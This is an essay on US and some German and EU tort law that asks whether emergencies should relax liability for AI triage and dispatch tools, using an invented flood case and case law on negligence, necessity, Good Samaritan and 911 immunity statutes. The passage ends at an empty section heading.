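# Should Emergencies Relax Liability for AI Used in Disaster Response and Triage?

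## How AI is used in emergencies and who can be sued when it errs

Emergency services, hospitals and relief agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide where scarce help should go first. Some of these tools are first used during a disaster, after less testing than buyers would normally ask for. When a tool errs and someone gets hurt, tort law lets the victim or the family seek compensation from whoever was at fault. Lawmakers have already loosened that rule for some who act in emergencies, including volunteers who stop at accidents, many American 911 emergency-call centres and the makers of certain pandemic products. Few authors have asked directly whether lawmakers should also loosen it for AI. Most of the relevant statutes and court decisions are American, and because the United States leaves tort law largely to its states, the same accident can have different legal outcomes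 in different states.

Emergency call centres use software to transcribe and sort calls, and sometimes to answer routine ones. An AI call-taker in Lake County, Indiana, handled more than 35,000 calls within months, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*. Hospitals use software to rank patients by how urgently they seem to need care. As a fire or flood approaches, models forecast where it will spread and help officials choose whom to evacuate and by which roads. Afterwards, image-recognition models compare satellite or aerial pictures to estimate which buildings have collapsed, and relief agencies use these estimates to decide where to send crews.

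### An invented case: the flood

In an invented case, a river floods a county overnight, and calls reach the county's emergency centre faster than its staff can answer them. The centre has licensed a tool that listens to calls and gives each one a priority. The company that makes it tested it only on calls from ordinary days, and the county has never used it live. The centre's director switches it on. A woman rings from a house where the water is rising, and the tool ranks her call as low priority. The call-taker, with dozens of people waiting, accepts the ranking. No boat comes in time, and the woman drowns.

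Three parties made choices that led to this death, under very different conditions. Months or years before the rain, the company that developed the tool chose the data, tested the tool only on ordinary calls, and decided what to tell buyers about that limit. Emergency law mostly excuses haste, and the developer was not rushed. A developer has a stronger defense if it rushes a tool out for a disaster already under way, or if a buyer uses the tool for a job the developer never offered it for.

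It is harder to decide whether an emergency should excuse the deployer, here the county, because an agency can adopt a tool either before a crisis or during one. An agency with time to prepare may still fail to do so. FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026) reports that a 2019 memo in Seattle warned that AI could introduce bias based on accents, disabilities and race, and that the fire department had not addressed the warning when it began using AI on live medical calls in 2023. A department that had four years to act cannot easily plead an emergency. The invented director can, at least in part, because her alternative that night was a queue of unanswered calls. But the county had held the licence before the flood and could have run a trial. NASEMSO's *Artificial Intelligence Use In EMS* (2025), guidance from state ambulance officials that is mainly about paperwork, recommends considering closely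 monitored pilots before wider use.

The responder, the person who acts on the output, was a call-taker who had only seconds and saw only a ranking. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, the Stanford researchers Mello and Guha (2024) list the chance that a human catches an error as one of four factors in a tool's legal risk. That chance depends partly on how much time the human has and how much she can see of how the tool works. Yet professional guidance tends to place responsibility on the responder. NASEMSO, for example, tells ambulance crews that AI errors never absolve them.

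*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, called for laws protecting physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. The group would place responsibility on vendors, and on hospitals that require staff to use a particular product. According to *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026), the AMA's general principle is that accountability should fall on whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm. The AMA is an interested party, but the principle fits the flood fairly well. The call-taker could not have known that the tool had never processed a disaster call, but the developer knew and the director could have asked.

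### What the family would have to prove

If the woman's family sues, the usual claim is negligence. Michelle Mello lists its four parts in *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* as duty, breach, causation and injury.

Duty means that the defendant owed care to people like the caller. A developer's duty is debatable, and Mello asks whether developers owe patients any care when a human makes the final decision.

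Breach means that the defendant fell below the standard of care, which is the conduct the law requires of a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances. Those circumstances include the emergency, so a call-taker during a flood is not held to the performance expected on a slow afternoon. Following common practice may not be enough to avoid breach, though. For medical care, Mello points to the American Law Institute's 2024 restatement of malpractice law, an influential summary for judges, under which a provider cannot defend deficient care by showing that many others give it too. On that view, a hospital that adopts an untested triage tool gains little by showing that neighbouring hospitals did the same.

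The flood claim is probably weakest on causation. The family must show that the woman would have lived but for the error, and if every boat was already out, a correct ranking might have changed nothing. Mello illustrates another difficulty with a hypothetical hospital tool that scans 60 factors in each patient's record every 15 minutes for signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool predicts better than the method it replaced, but it misses one man with unusual readings, and he dies. If staff do better overall with it than without it, a court cannot simply assume that the man would have lived without the tool. It may also be unclear which part failed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that even a detailed investigation of an accident with an autonomous machine may not show whether the fault lay in a coding choice, imperfect training data or an unforeseen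 interaction between subsystems.

Injury is the one part that nobody would dispute.

The family could also sue the tool's maker under product liability law, arguing that the tool was defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* explains that a plaintiff claiming a design defect must show that the risk was foreseeable, that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, and that leaving that design out made the product unreasonably unsafe. In the flood case, the obvious alternative is a tool trained and tested on disaster calls, if enough recordings exist. A claim about warnings looks simpler, since the only question is whether the developer told the county what it had not tested. For any of these claims, the family must first persuade the court that software is a product. Courts have hesitated to treat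 standalone software as one, particularly if it only gives advice, according to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a survey by the law firm Hogan Lovells. For some medical devices, federal approval can also block injury claims under state law.

Claims against the county fall under a third body of law. Traditionally, people can sue a government only as far as it consents. American legislatures have partly consented through statutes that allow ordinary negligence claims against public bodies but commonly exclude some areas, such as policy choices left to officials' discretion. The decision to switch on the tool might count as such a choice, but a call-taker's handling of one call is less likely to. Many courts also hold that a government's duty to protect the public is not automatically a duty to each member of it. The family could therefore lose against the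 county even if it proved carelessness at every step.

### Immunity, indemnity, safe harbour and a lower standard

These four terms have very different results for the family, but people who want to relax liability in emergencies often use them interchangeably.

| Rule | What it does | Can the family still recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Immunity | Bars or limits the lawsuit, even if the defendant was at fault | Not from that defendant, unless an exception applies |
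| Indemnity | Someone else, often the state, promises to pay what the defendant owes | Yes, provided the promise holds good |
| Safe harbour | Protects a defendant who met stated conditions, such as prior testing | Only if the defendant missed a condition |
| Lower standard of care | Changes what counts as fault | Only if the conduct fell below the lower mark |

Immunity usually covers ordinary negligence but not gross negligence, which is an extreme departure from the standard of care. It can also cover injuries other than infection. According to Justia's *Alabama Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court held that a COVID-19 immunity act the state passed during the pandemic covered a hospital patient's injury because it occurred in connection with her treatment for the disease. The act applied even though her family's claim did not concern catching or spreading COVID-19.

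Immunity and a lower standard can lead to the same outcome in different ways. Under a lower standard, a court still examines what the director knew and did, and may find that she acted reasonably given the conditions that night. Immunity can end the case before the court examines her conduct. Under a safe harbour, the court looks at earlier conduct, such as whether the county tested the tool, rather than at what happened during the flood.

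Indemnity also appears in private contracts outside emergencies. Mello and Guha advise hospitals to bargain for clauses under which developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for poor deployment or misuse. Vendors can also bargain for terms that favor them. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes the AMA's framework for clinical AI, which targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

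Protecting one party from liability can leave another bearing more of the loss, depending on how a state divides fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the main rules. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect everything from any defendant who bears some fault. Suppose a jury values the family's loss at $1 million and puts 60% of the fault on the county, which is immune, and 40% on the developer. The family collects $400,000 under the proportionate rule, but the developer can owe the full $1 million under the joint rule. States also differ on whether a jury may assign a share to an immune party. If jurors think the dead woman should have left earlier, most states reduce the award, and a few bar it entirely.

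### What courts have seen so far

Courts have decided few cases about AI injuries, almost all of them outside emergencies. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Malpractice Claims Involving AI Tools Are Emerging*, calls all 51 malpractice cases, but the study also included injuries outside health care. Most of the evidence concerns conventional software, and Mello told Stanford's Scope blog that the signals from courts about AI in particular were "pretty faint". Court decisions also cover only a small share of disputes, because few negligent injuries become claims and cases that settle leave no ruling to study.

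The medical cases fell into three groups. Some patients sued over software that manages care, as in *Lowe v. Cerner*, where the plaintiffs said a confusing screen led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. Others sued after a clinician relied on software to make a decision. The rest concerned software inside devices, such as an infusion pump that gave a lethal dose of morphine after someone made an error in reprogramming it. In all three groups, plaintiffs struggled when they could show that the software had erred but not how or why. Because algorithms perform differently for different kinds of patient, it was also hard to prove that a doctor should have distrusted the output for a particular patient. Courts drew no clear line between AI and older software, and Guha told Kusterbeck that "courts do not seem to be exceptionalizing AI".

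*Sampson v. HeartWise*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in May 2023, comes closest to the flood, because the problem was again that a tool was used on someone outside the group it was meant for. (The opinion is on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*.) Joshua Sampson was 29, and his father had recently died of a congenital heart defect. A clinic gave him heart and other tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software marked each result "normal" or "abnormal". It marked his heart ultrasound normal. Seventeen days after a nurse practitioner went through the report with him, he collapsed and died of an inherited heart condition. His widow's own cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put Sampson through it, but said he was not criticising HeartWise.

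The widow lost her negligence claim against the developer. Bettelheim attributes this to the licence, which left final medical decisions to the doctors, but the way she framed her claim also mattered. She accused HeartWise of misreading scans and missing a diagnosis, which were the doctors' jobs, and offered no evidence that its protocols were wrong or that it had entered the data badly. Her fraud claim against HeartWise survived because there was evidence that the family had relied on what the company said about its programme. Her negligence claims against the clinic and its doctors also survived, but on procedural grounds, because the defendants had never properly challenged them in the lower court. A family suing over the flood would do well to focus on the developer's testing and sales material rather than on the single wrong ranking.

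Hogan Lovells still finds little case law on duty, causation or the division of liability. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that in most states the health-care provider remains the liable party when an AI tool is involved. But new suits increasingly name developers. A Florida pastor sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In a suit closer to emergency work, the family of a Pennsylvania firefighter who died by suicide alleges that an AI chatbot answered his call to the national suicide hotline and, after he described his plan, asked about his pain level and a survey (Nicol, 2026, *Allegheny County, PA, Firefighter Found Dead*). No court has tested the allegations in either suit.

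Ordinary dispatch suits still focus on human error. Lyons (2026), in *Lawsuit alleges Cincinnati 911 failures led to death of man*, covers a mother's claim that city staff misclassified a call and so triggered a needless lights-and-sirens response. The one reported suit over a 911 centre's AI is about jobs. In it, dispatchers in Onondaga County, New York, argue through their union that state law forbids handing public employees' work to software (Police1, *N.Y. dispatcher union sues*, 2026). No reported judgment appears to decide who is liable when an AI tool misranks an emergency call.

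With so few verdicts, experiments with mock jurors are the best hint of how a trial might go. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes simulated malpractice cases, published in *NEJM AI*, in which jurors sided with the patient more often when the AI had contradicted the radiologist than when the two had agreed. When the AI had flagged a problem the doctor missed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for a brain bleed and 78.7% for lung cancer. Fewer ruled against the doctor once they knew the AI's error rate. If the pattern carries over to dispatch, which nobody has shown, a call-taker who accepts the tool's low ranking of a call is safer in court than one who overrides the tool and turns out to be wrong.

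Nguyen and colleagues studied whom people blame once they are told that an AI system cannot be held legally responsible. They gave 199 American participants accounts of harm involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam, and 36% assigned some of the fault to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and asked them to divide the blame again. Depending on the method of counting, blame shifted to the user or the victim in 27% to 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI. None of the scenarios was an emergency. In the flood, the user was the call-taker, who had only seconds to act, and the victim was the woman in the house.

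## What the common law and Good Samaritan statutes already excuse

American law already makes allowances for people who act in a crisis. Judges developed two of them, the sudden emergency doctrine and the defence of necessity, in disputes over road accidents, ships and burning houses. Legislatures later added Good Samaritan statutes, which protect people who stop to help. Health officials wrote crisis standards of care, which guide patient treatment when a disaster makes normal care impossible. Almost none of this law was made with AI in mind, so it applies to the flood case only by analogy. The analogy helps the call-taker somewhat, the county less and the developer hardly at all.

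### Sudden emergency

A driver who swerves to avoid a car in her lane may hit something she would have missed with more time to think. Under the sudden emergency doctrine, a jury compares her with a reasonable person who had the same few seconds. Section 296 of the American Law Institute's older restatement of tort law, reproduced in Dog Bite Law's *Sudden Emergency Doctrine*, makes the emergency one factor in judging whether her choice was reasonable. Section 9 of the newer *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010) keeps that approach.

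In *Mohr v. Carlson*, excerpted in the New York Appellate Digest (2014), a New York appeals court explained that an emergency does not automatically absolve a defendant, who must still have acted reasonably under the circumstances. The jury ordinarily decides whether there was an emergency and whether the response was reasonable. So a defendant who pleads a sudden emergency often has to go to trial, which an immunity might spare her.

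Courts also refuse the doctrine to people who should have expected the emergency. *Emergency Doctrine*, a summary of New York law, describes a case in which a bank guard shot a bystander during a robbery. The bank could not plead an emergency, because a bank would probably anticipate a holdup. People also cannot plead an emergency they helped cause. In California, as Doucette (2022) explains, the defendant must also have had at least one other course of action that looks safer in hindsight, so the doctrine does not cover someone who had no choice to make.

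The medical cases are the closest to triage, and in two of them appeals courts ruled against doctors who had faced real crises. *Trial Court Erred In Instructing Jury on Emergency* (Professional Negligence Law Reporter, 2019) summarises *Crayton v. Sher*, in which a patient's breathing tube became blocked. The anaesthesiologist, Gary Sher, first tried conservative measures while a colleague went to another part of the hospital for equipment. When he eventually replaced the tube, it took less than a minute, but the patient died that evening. The court ruled that the trial judge should not have instructed the jury on the emergency doctrine, because a blocked tube was foreseeable and Sher was trained to deal with it.

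In *Vandyke v. Foulk* (2017), a Tennessee court held that the sudden emergency doctrine did not apply to a doctor who had even minimal time to reflect, according to *Sudden Emergency Instruction Error in Medical Malpractice Case* on the law firm blog Day on Torts. The heart rate of the second of two premature twins had dropped during delivery. The attending doctor talked briefly with two residents, then with a more senior colleague, and decided to use forceps. The baby suffered a skull fracture and died a few hours later. The court also noted that the team had moved the mother to an operating room beforehand, so the crisis was sudden but not unexpected.

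Michigan legislators once tried to write the emergency doctrine into medical malpractice law. Richard Joslin, a defence lawyer there, told Relias Media that the bills failed after trial lawyers opposed them, as did some health-care providers who feared for the quality of care.

Some states have stopped giving juries a separate instruction on emergencies. Courts devised it partly to soften the old rule of contributory negligence, under which an injured person who was even slightly careless recovered nothing. The instruction let jurors forgive a victim's split-second mistake. The Oregon Supreme Court's *Bjorndal v. Weitman* (2008) traces this use to an 1839 case about a passenger hurt in a stagecoach accident caused by a drunken driver. Few states still apply the contributory negligence rule, so the instruction has lost much of its purpose. The Oregon court also thought the instruction confused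 jurors by inviting them to ask whether a driver had made the "wisest choice" instead of whether he had used reasonable care. It confined its ruling to vehicle accidents.

The Colorado Supreme Court went further in *Bedor v. Johnson* (2013) and abolished the emergency instruction in all negligence cases. Michael Johnson had slid on an icy patch near Telluride and hit an oncoming car. The patch formed there regularly in winter, and he had encountered it before. There was also conflicting evidence about whether he had been speeding or drunk. The jury heard the instruction and found him not negligent, but the court reversed the verdict. It worried mainly that the instruction focuses jurors on the moments after the emergency begins and distracts them from what the defendant did earlier. Two justices dissented. Justice Eid agreed that the instruction only repeats the ordinary rule, but for that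 reason she doubted that it had done any harm. Justice Boatright thought it helped jurors.

The Colorado court's worry applies to the flood, since a jury that looked only at that night would miss the months when the county held the licence but ran no trial. The county's case is also weaker because an emergency centre should expect a flood at least as much as a bank should expect a robbery. If the director spent even a few minutes deciding whether to switch on the tool, she had more time than the doctors in Tennessee.

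The call-taker is better placed, though perhaps not because of the doctrine. A court may refuse to apply it because answering emergency calls is her job, as clearing airways was Sher's. She can reply that she had trained for one bad call after another, but never for dozens of people waiting and an unfamiliar ranking on the screen. Even without the doctrine, jurors must judge her against a reasonable call-taker in those conditions. The doctrine does not help the developer, which made its decisions long before the rain. Even a developer that rushed a tool out during a disaster would have had hours or days to think.

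### Necessity

Necessity is a defence for people who deliberately interfere with someone else's property, and occasionally with a person, to avert a greater harm. In the Supreme Court of Vermont's *Sylvester A. Ploof v. Henry W. Putnam* (1908), a man sailing on Lake Champlain with his wife and two children tied his sloop to a private dock when a violent storm came up. The dock owner's servant untied it, and the storm drove it ashore, wrecking it and injuring the family. The court held that, if these facts were true, necessity had justified the mooring and the family could sue the dock owner.

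The Vermont judges also retold an old English case, *Mouse's Case*. A ferry was carrying 47 passengers to London when a storm threatened to sink it, and one passenger threw another's casket overboard to lighten the load. This was lawful, so the casket's owner had to bear the loss. But if the ferryman had overloaded the boat, the owner could recover the loss from him, so the emergency did not excuse a person whose earlier carelessness had made it worse.

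Private necessity covers acts that protect the defendant's own interests or those of a few people. It excuses the act, but the defendant must still pay for the damage. The steamship *Reynolds* was unloading at Duluth in November 1905 when a storm made it unsafe to leave. The crew kept the ship tied up and replaced the ropes as they wore through, and the waves threw it against the dock, doing $500 of damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transp. Co* (1910), the Supreme Court of Minnesota agreed that the crew had shown good seamanship, but made the shipowner pay because the crew had saved the ship by deliberately holding it where it damaged the dock. The owner would have owed nothing if the ropes had parted without anyone's negligence and the ship had drifted into another dock. Two judges dissented, arguing that the damage was an inevitable accident and that a dock owner who contracts with ships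 accepts that risk.

Public necessity, which covers acts that protect a whole community, has traditionally excused payment as well. On 24 December 1849 John Geary, then the chief magistrate of San Francisco, blew up a house to stop a fire from spreading while the owners were still carrying out their goods. They won $7,500 at trial, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the award in *Surocco v. Geary* (1853). The court held that someone who destroys a building in good faith and under apparent necessity is not personally liable, and that the fire would have consumed this house within minutes. It added that the necessity must be clear in each case, and hoped that the legislature would arrange compensation. In a later dispute about flood works, the same court recognised that an authority that goes too far must pay for the property it damages.

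A defence like this probably would not cover a tool that ranks a drowning woman too low, because the county misjudged how urgently she needed help rather than deciding to sacrifice her for the sake of others. The Minnesota judges drew the same distinction when they said that an accident with the ropes would have led to liability only if someone had been negligent. The negligence rules therefore apply to a mistaken ranking.

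Necessity excuses killing less readily than it excuses destroying docks and houses. In 1884 an English court refused to accept it as a defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed and eaten a cabin boy, although the *Surocco* opinion quotes an old maxim that a shipwrecked man may keep a plank to himself even if another drowns. Unlike those sailors, a dispatcher who knowingly sends the only boat to a family of five instead of to one woman harms nobody directly. She hardly needs the defence of necessity, because choosing the larger group is very likely reasonable.

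Necessity fits better when a tool recommends deliberate damage. Suppose a model forecasts that a wildfire will reach a valley, a fire chief has crews bulldoze an orchard to make a firebreak, and the wind then turns. Under *Surocco* the chief could argue that the necessity was apparent, and a court would have to decide whether a model's forecast was enough to show that. New Jersey's *American Print Works v Lawrence* (1847) is harsher towards private citizens, who are liable for destroying a building if they misjudge the need. But the judges also accepted a statute that made the judgment of certain officials conclusive. A legislature could do the same for officials who follow a forecasting tool, though the New Jersey ruling concerned a human judgment about a fire already burning.

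*Vincent* may be more useful to the flood family as an argument about fairness than as a rule of law. If a county uses a tool that sorts thousands of calls faster but misranks a few people, the public benefits while those few bear the harm. The Minnesota court thought that whoever benefits from such a choice should compensate for the loss, even if the choice was sensible. But the case concerned damage to a dock, and extending it to injured people would be a considerable step.

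### Good Samaritans and volunteers

American common law generally imposes no duty to rescue a stranger, but someone who starts to help and does it badly can be sued. Good Samaritan statutes remove most of that risk to encourage people to help. California's statute (Health and Safety Code section 1799.102) is fairly typical. It protects a person who, in good faith and without compensation, gives medical or nonmedical help at the scene of an emergency, except in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It does not apply in emergency departments or other places that usually offer medical care.

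The three parties to the flood measure up poorly against these elements.

| Usual element | Call-taker | County | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | No, she earns a wage | No, it acts through paid staff | No, it sold a licence |
| Good faith | Yes | Probably | Probably |
| At the scene | Doubtful, she is on the phone | No | No |
| No gross negligence | Probably | Open to argument | Open to argument |
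| A natural person | Yes | No | No |

Being paid is enough to disqualify all three from Good Samaritan protection in a state like California. These laws are meant to encourage people to stop and help, and a county call-taker already has to help. Joslin made the same point about doctors, who are protected when they help someone they come across while out shopping, but not when they do their ordinary work.

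The wording of Good Samaritan statutes varies from state to state, and small differences matter. Alaska's statute, which appears in Recreation Law's *Good Samaritan Laws by state*, covers emergency care or counselling by a person "at a hospital or any other location", so it might cover help given by telephone. Courts have sometimes read these laws narrowly. In *Van Horn v. Watson* (2008), the California Supreme Court held that an earlier version of the state's statute protected only medical care, so a woman who had pulled a colleague out of a crashed car could be sued for allegedly making her injuries worse. The legislature widened the statute the next year. It will remain unclear whether ranking a call counts as giving care until a court or legislature settles the matter.

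The U.S. Volunteer Protection Act, *Public Law 105-19* (1997), protects volunteers of nonprofit organisations and government bodies from liability if they act within their responsibilities and hold any licence the work requires. It applies even when the volunteer is not at the scene and there is no emergency. It does not cover gross negligence or worse misconduct, or harm a volunteer causes while operating a vehicle or boat for which the state requires a licence or insurance. A volunteer who sorts flood messages with an AI tool for a relief charity may therefore have more protection than one who steers the rescue boat.

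The Act leaves the charity's own liability unchanged. It protects only individual volunteers, who may receive expenses but no more than $500 a year in place of pay. An unpaid programmer who builds a mapping tool for the charity during the flood could well qualify, but a software company that donates the same tool could not, nor could its salaried engineers. Under the U.S. Code (2020), a state may opt out of the Act for lawsuits in its own courts between its own citizens. States may also limit the protection to volunteers whose organisation provides a financially secure source of recovery for the people they harm, which would bring it closer to an indemnity.

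German law reaches a similar position through a more general rule. Under section 680 of the German Civil Code, someone who acts on another person's behalf without being asked, to avert an imminent danger to that person, is liable only for intent and gross negligence. The text does not exclude professionals, but the courts have refused this protection to public services. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice denied it to a town whose fire service had used a polluting foam on a burning warehouse. The court reasoned that private helpers need encouragement to step in, whereas firefighters have a duty to act and deal with danger as their normal work. In 2019 it ruled the same way on schoolteachers whose pupil had collapsed in a sports lesson. A German county in the flood case would probably be liable for ordinary negligence.

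### Defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator (AED) is the portable device found in airports and gyms that can restart the heart of someone who has collapsed. It analyses the heart rhythm and determines whether a shock is needed, and the bystander follows its instructions. Laws that protect the bystander from liability are therefore the closest existing precedent for protecting people who rely on a machine's assessment in an emergency.

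The main federal provision is the U.S. Code's *Liability regarding emergency use of automated external defibrillators* (2000). Anyone who uses or tries to use an AED on a person who seems to be having a medical emergency is immune from civil liability for the resulting harm. Whoever acquired the device is also immune, unless the harm came from their failure to tell local emergency services where it was, to maintain and test it properly, or to train the employees they expected to use it.

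The federal immunity for using an AED does not cover gross negligence. It also excludes licensed health professionals who use an AED as part of their job, and hospitals and clinics whose staff use one at work. It displaces state law only where a state gives a class of people no immunity of its own.

The federal provision protects only people who use or acquire a device, not manufacturers. Alabama's statute protects the doctor who helps to place a device, the person who trains its users and whoever is responsible for the site, but it expressly excludes designers, manufacturers and sellers.

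Congress had evidence that automated external defibrillators (AEDs) were safe and effective before it limited the liability of people who use or acquire them. A U.S. House of Representatives report on the bill found that even lay people could use AEDs safely and effectively, because the device will not allow a shock until it has analysed the heart rhythm and determined that one is needed. According to the report, communities that combined wide access to AEDs with training and maintenance achieved cardiac arrest survival rates of up to 20%. Findings in the notes to the U.S. Code also describe limiting the liability of users and acquirers as a way to encourage wider use.

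The flood tool had no such record, because its maker had tested it only on ordinary calls. Errors by the two machines also have different effects. A person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without help, so an AED that wrongly withholds a shock usually leaves the victim no worse off than if nobody had brought one. But a dispatch tool that wrongly lowers a caller's priority can leave her further back in the queue than she would have been without it.

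If a legislature copied the AED rules for dispatch software, the county would have to show that it had maintained and tested the tool and trained its staff to gain immunity, which it could not do on the facts of the flood. The developer could still be sued. The call-taker's protection would depend on whether legislators also copied the exclusion for professionals at work, which would deny immunity to the person with the least time to question the software.

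### Crisis standards of care

In a disaster, hospitals sometimes run out of beds, ventilators or staff and treat patients in ways that would be unacceptable on a normal day. In 2009 the Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body now called the National Academy of Medicine, described crisis standards of care as a substantial change in usual operations and in the level of care that can be delivered, made necessary by a pervasive or catastrophic disaster. Many states have written plans on this model, which typically set out who can activate them and how staff should then ration what they have. Idaho activated its plan statewide in September 2021, when COVID-19 patients were overwhelming its hospitals.

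Following a state plan for rationing care in a crisis helps a defendant but is rarely a complete defence. A health department's guidance does not change the law of negligence by itself. Experts in a malpractice trial testify about what a reasonable professional would have done in the circumstances, and the plan is good evidence of that. The patient's family can still argue that the hospital invoked the plan too early or applied it wrongly, or that the plan was unreasonable. A plan also does not override other laws. In 2020 Alabama withdrew old ventilator guidelines after a federal civil rights investigation into complaints that they discriminated against people with intellectual disabilities and older patients. A hospital that rationed care with a biased AI score would face the same problem, even if a state plan recommended the score.

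Some legislatures have gone further and tied immunity to these conditions. Under section 8.01-225.02 of Virginia's code, health-care providers who respond to a disaster are not liable for ordinary negligence if officials have declared an emergency and the disaster caused a lack of resources that kept the providers from giving the usual level of care. The shortage must also have led to the injury. It is doubtful that a court would treat the call-taker as a health-care provider, but even if it did, the flood family could argue that the shortage did not cause the woman's death. If a boat was free and went to someone less urgent, she died because of the ranking.

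A plan that names a particular AI tool would strengthen the legal position of the people who use it. A nurse who follows the score that her state's plan prescribes can cite the plan in her defense, and so can her hospital. The county in the flood case has no such document, since the director chose the tool on the night. The developer cannot rely on crisis standards directly, because they cover people who give care, not products. At most it could argue that whoever wrote the plan knew about the tool's limits and accepted them.

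Courts may also separate care during a disaster from preparation for it. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, a hospital lost power and a patient who depended on a ventilator died. Her family accused the hospital of failing to provide adequate emergency power and a proper evacuation plan. In *LaCoste v. Pendleton Methodist Hospital* (2007), the Louisiana Supreme Court held that these were claims of general negligence, not medical malpractice, so the state's special limits on malpractice suits did not apply. The flood family could likewise base its case against the county on the county's failure to run the trial.

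## Statutes that already protect emergency services and emergency products

The common law and the Good Samaritan acts hardly protect the flood tool's developer, but some American statutes on 911 service may protect it substantially. Their drafters probably had telephone companies in mind, and none of the provisions below mentions AI, but a few use words broad enough to cover a software supplier. Congress has gone further for medical products in a pandemic, barring almost every lawsuit. The European Union has mostly kept liability in place. It lets emergency bodies start using a tool before the usual checks are complete, but the maker must still compensate people whom a defective tool injures.

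### 911 centres and their vendors

North Carolina's rule is probably the most useful to a developer. Under the state's *Limitation of liability* statute, section 143B-1413, a 911 call centre, its employees and its vendors owe no damages for harm connected with running the 911 system unless they were grossly negligent or worse. The statute expressly covers call taking and dispatching, so it fairly clearly protects a company that sells a county a program for ranking 911 calls.

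A separate subsection gives stronger protection to phone companies, 911 system providers and the vendors of either. They are liable for injuries and deaths connected with "developing, adopting, implementing, maintaining, or operating" the system only if they committed wanton or wilful misconduct. Courts define that term in various ways, but it roughly means that the defendant knew of the danger and ignored it, or meant to do wrong.

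The flood tool's developer could fall under either subsection, depending on how the county bought the tool. If the county licensed it directly, the developer was a vendor of the call centre and would be liable for gross negligence. If the county got the same tool, with the same testing, as part of a package from its 911 system provider, the developer was that provider's vendor and would be liable only for wanton or wilful misconduct.

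The family has one argument based on the wording. "Developing" and "adopting" appear only in the stronger subsection, so a lawyer could argue that the legislature left them out of the rule for call centres and their vendors, and that training the tool on ordinary calls was development and the county's purchase was adoption. But that rule extends to anything "in connection with" operating the system, and its examples include a catch-all for other matters related to 911 service, so the defendants' reading seems more natural.

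North Carolina also withdraws the protection from call centres, their employees and their vendors to the extent that a liability insurance policy covers the claim. An insured county could therefore have to pay for ordinary negligence, up to its policy limit, and so could an insured developer that had sold to the county directly. This would leave the family in nearly the same position as an indemnity would. Phone companies and 911 system providers keep their immunity even if they are insured.

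Rhode Island's rule is much narrower. The Rhode Island General Assembly's *Emergency services included in system* protects a 911 operator who gives emergency assistance from liability for ordinary negligence, but not for gross negligence. It does not mention vendors. In Rhode Island, the flood family would probably lose a suit against the call-taker unless she had been grossly negligent, but the developer would not have this protection.

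Tennessee protects more people, though still not vendors. Under the text reproduced in Pocket Law's *Immunity of Emergency Communications District Boards, State, Counties, and Municipalities and Employees*, which took effect in 2021, the boards that run 911 districts are immune unless they are grossly negligent. So are dispatch staff and the counties and cities responsible for them, provided the staff keep up the training that state law requires. The legislature evidently assumed that a trained person would handle calls. If a Tennessee centre let software handle a call alone, as the centre in Lake County, Indiana, does with routine calls, its lawyers would have to identify an employee whose act or omission the immunity could cover. That might be the supervisor who set up the software, since the rule also covers employees who manage or supervise the service.

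States that protect the centre but not its vendor give the family's lawyers an obvious reason to concentrate on the developer.

Louisiana's law is less clear. The Louisiana Legislature's *Indemnification of board members; limitation of liability* protects 911 districts, sheriffs and any "service provider" from liability, short of gross negligence, for acts in the "development, design, installation, operation, maintenance, performance, or provision" of 911 services. The flood family would be complaining about development and design, so its case against the developer might depend entirely on whether an AI company is a service provider, a term the section doesn't define. A neighbouring section, the Louisiana Legislature's *Funding; definitions; emergency telephone service charge*, defines a "service supplier" as a company that provides telephone service or internet calling, but that definition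 applies only within that section. The developer could argue that the legislature chose a different word because it meant something wider, while the family could argue that both words mean phone companies.

Mississippi's highest court read such a definition literally. According to the opinion on FindLaw, an individual 911 call-taker was not a "service supplier", which the legislature had defined as someone who provides telephone service. An AI developer does not provide telephone service either, so it probably would not qualify.

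The Louisiana section also contains a true indemnity. The parish, the state's version of a county, must defend the 911 district and its board members and pay for harm that a member causes in official work, unless the member's misconduct was wilful or wanton. If a jury found that the board had been grossly negligent in buying the flood tool, the district would lose its immunity, but the parish would apparently still have to pay the family. Another immunity might prevent this, however. According to the Louisiana Legislature's *Government Immunities from Liability*, the state's attorney general has taken the view that the immunity for emergency preparedness covers members of 911 districts when they prepare for emergencies or make policy.

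The New York State Legislature's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 29-I* (2014) protects mobile phone companies, intermediaries that pass alerts along for the state, and their vendors from liability for sending or failing to send an emergency alert, provided they "acted reasonably and in good faith". A company that acted reasonably would usually have won a negligence case anyway, so the immunity may add little beyond a chance of ending the case earlier. It also covers only the transmission of alerts. If an AI model drew the evacuation zone in the wrong place and the phone company correctly delivered the warning to that zone, the model's developer would have trouble claiming the immunity unless it was also a vendor helping to send the message.

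### Gross negligence in an ambulance case

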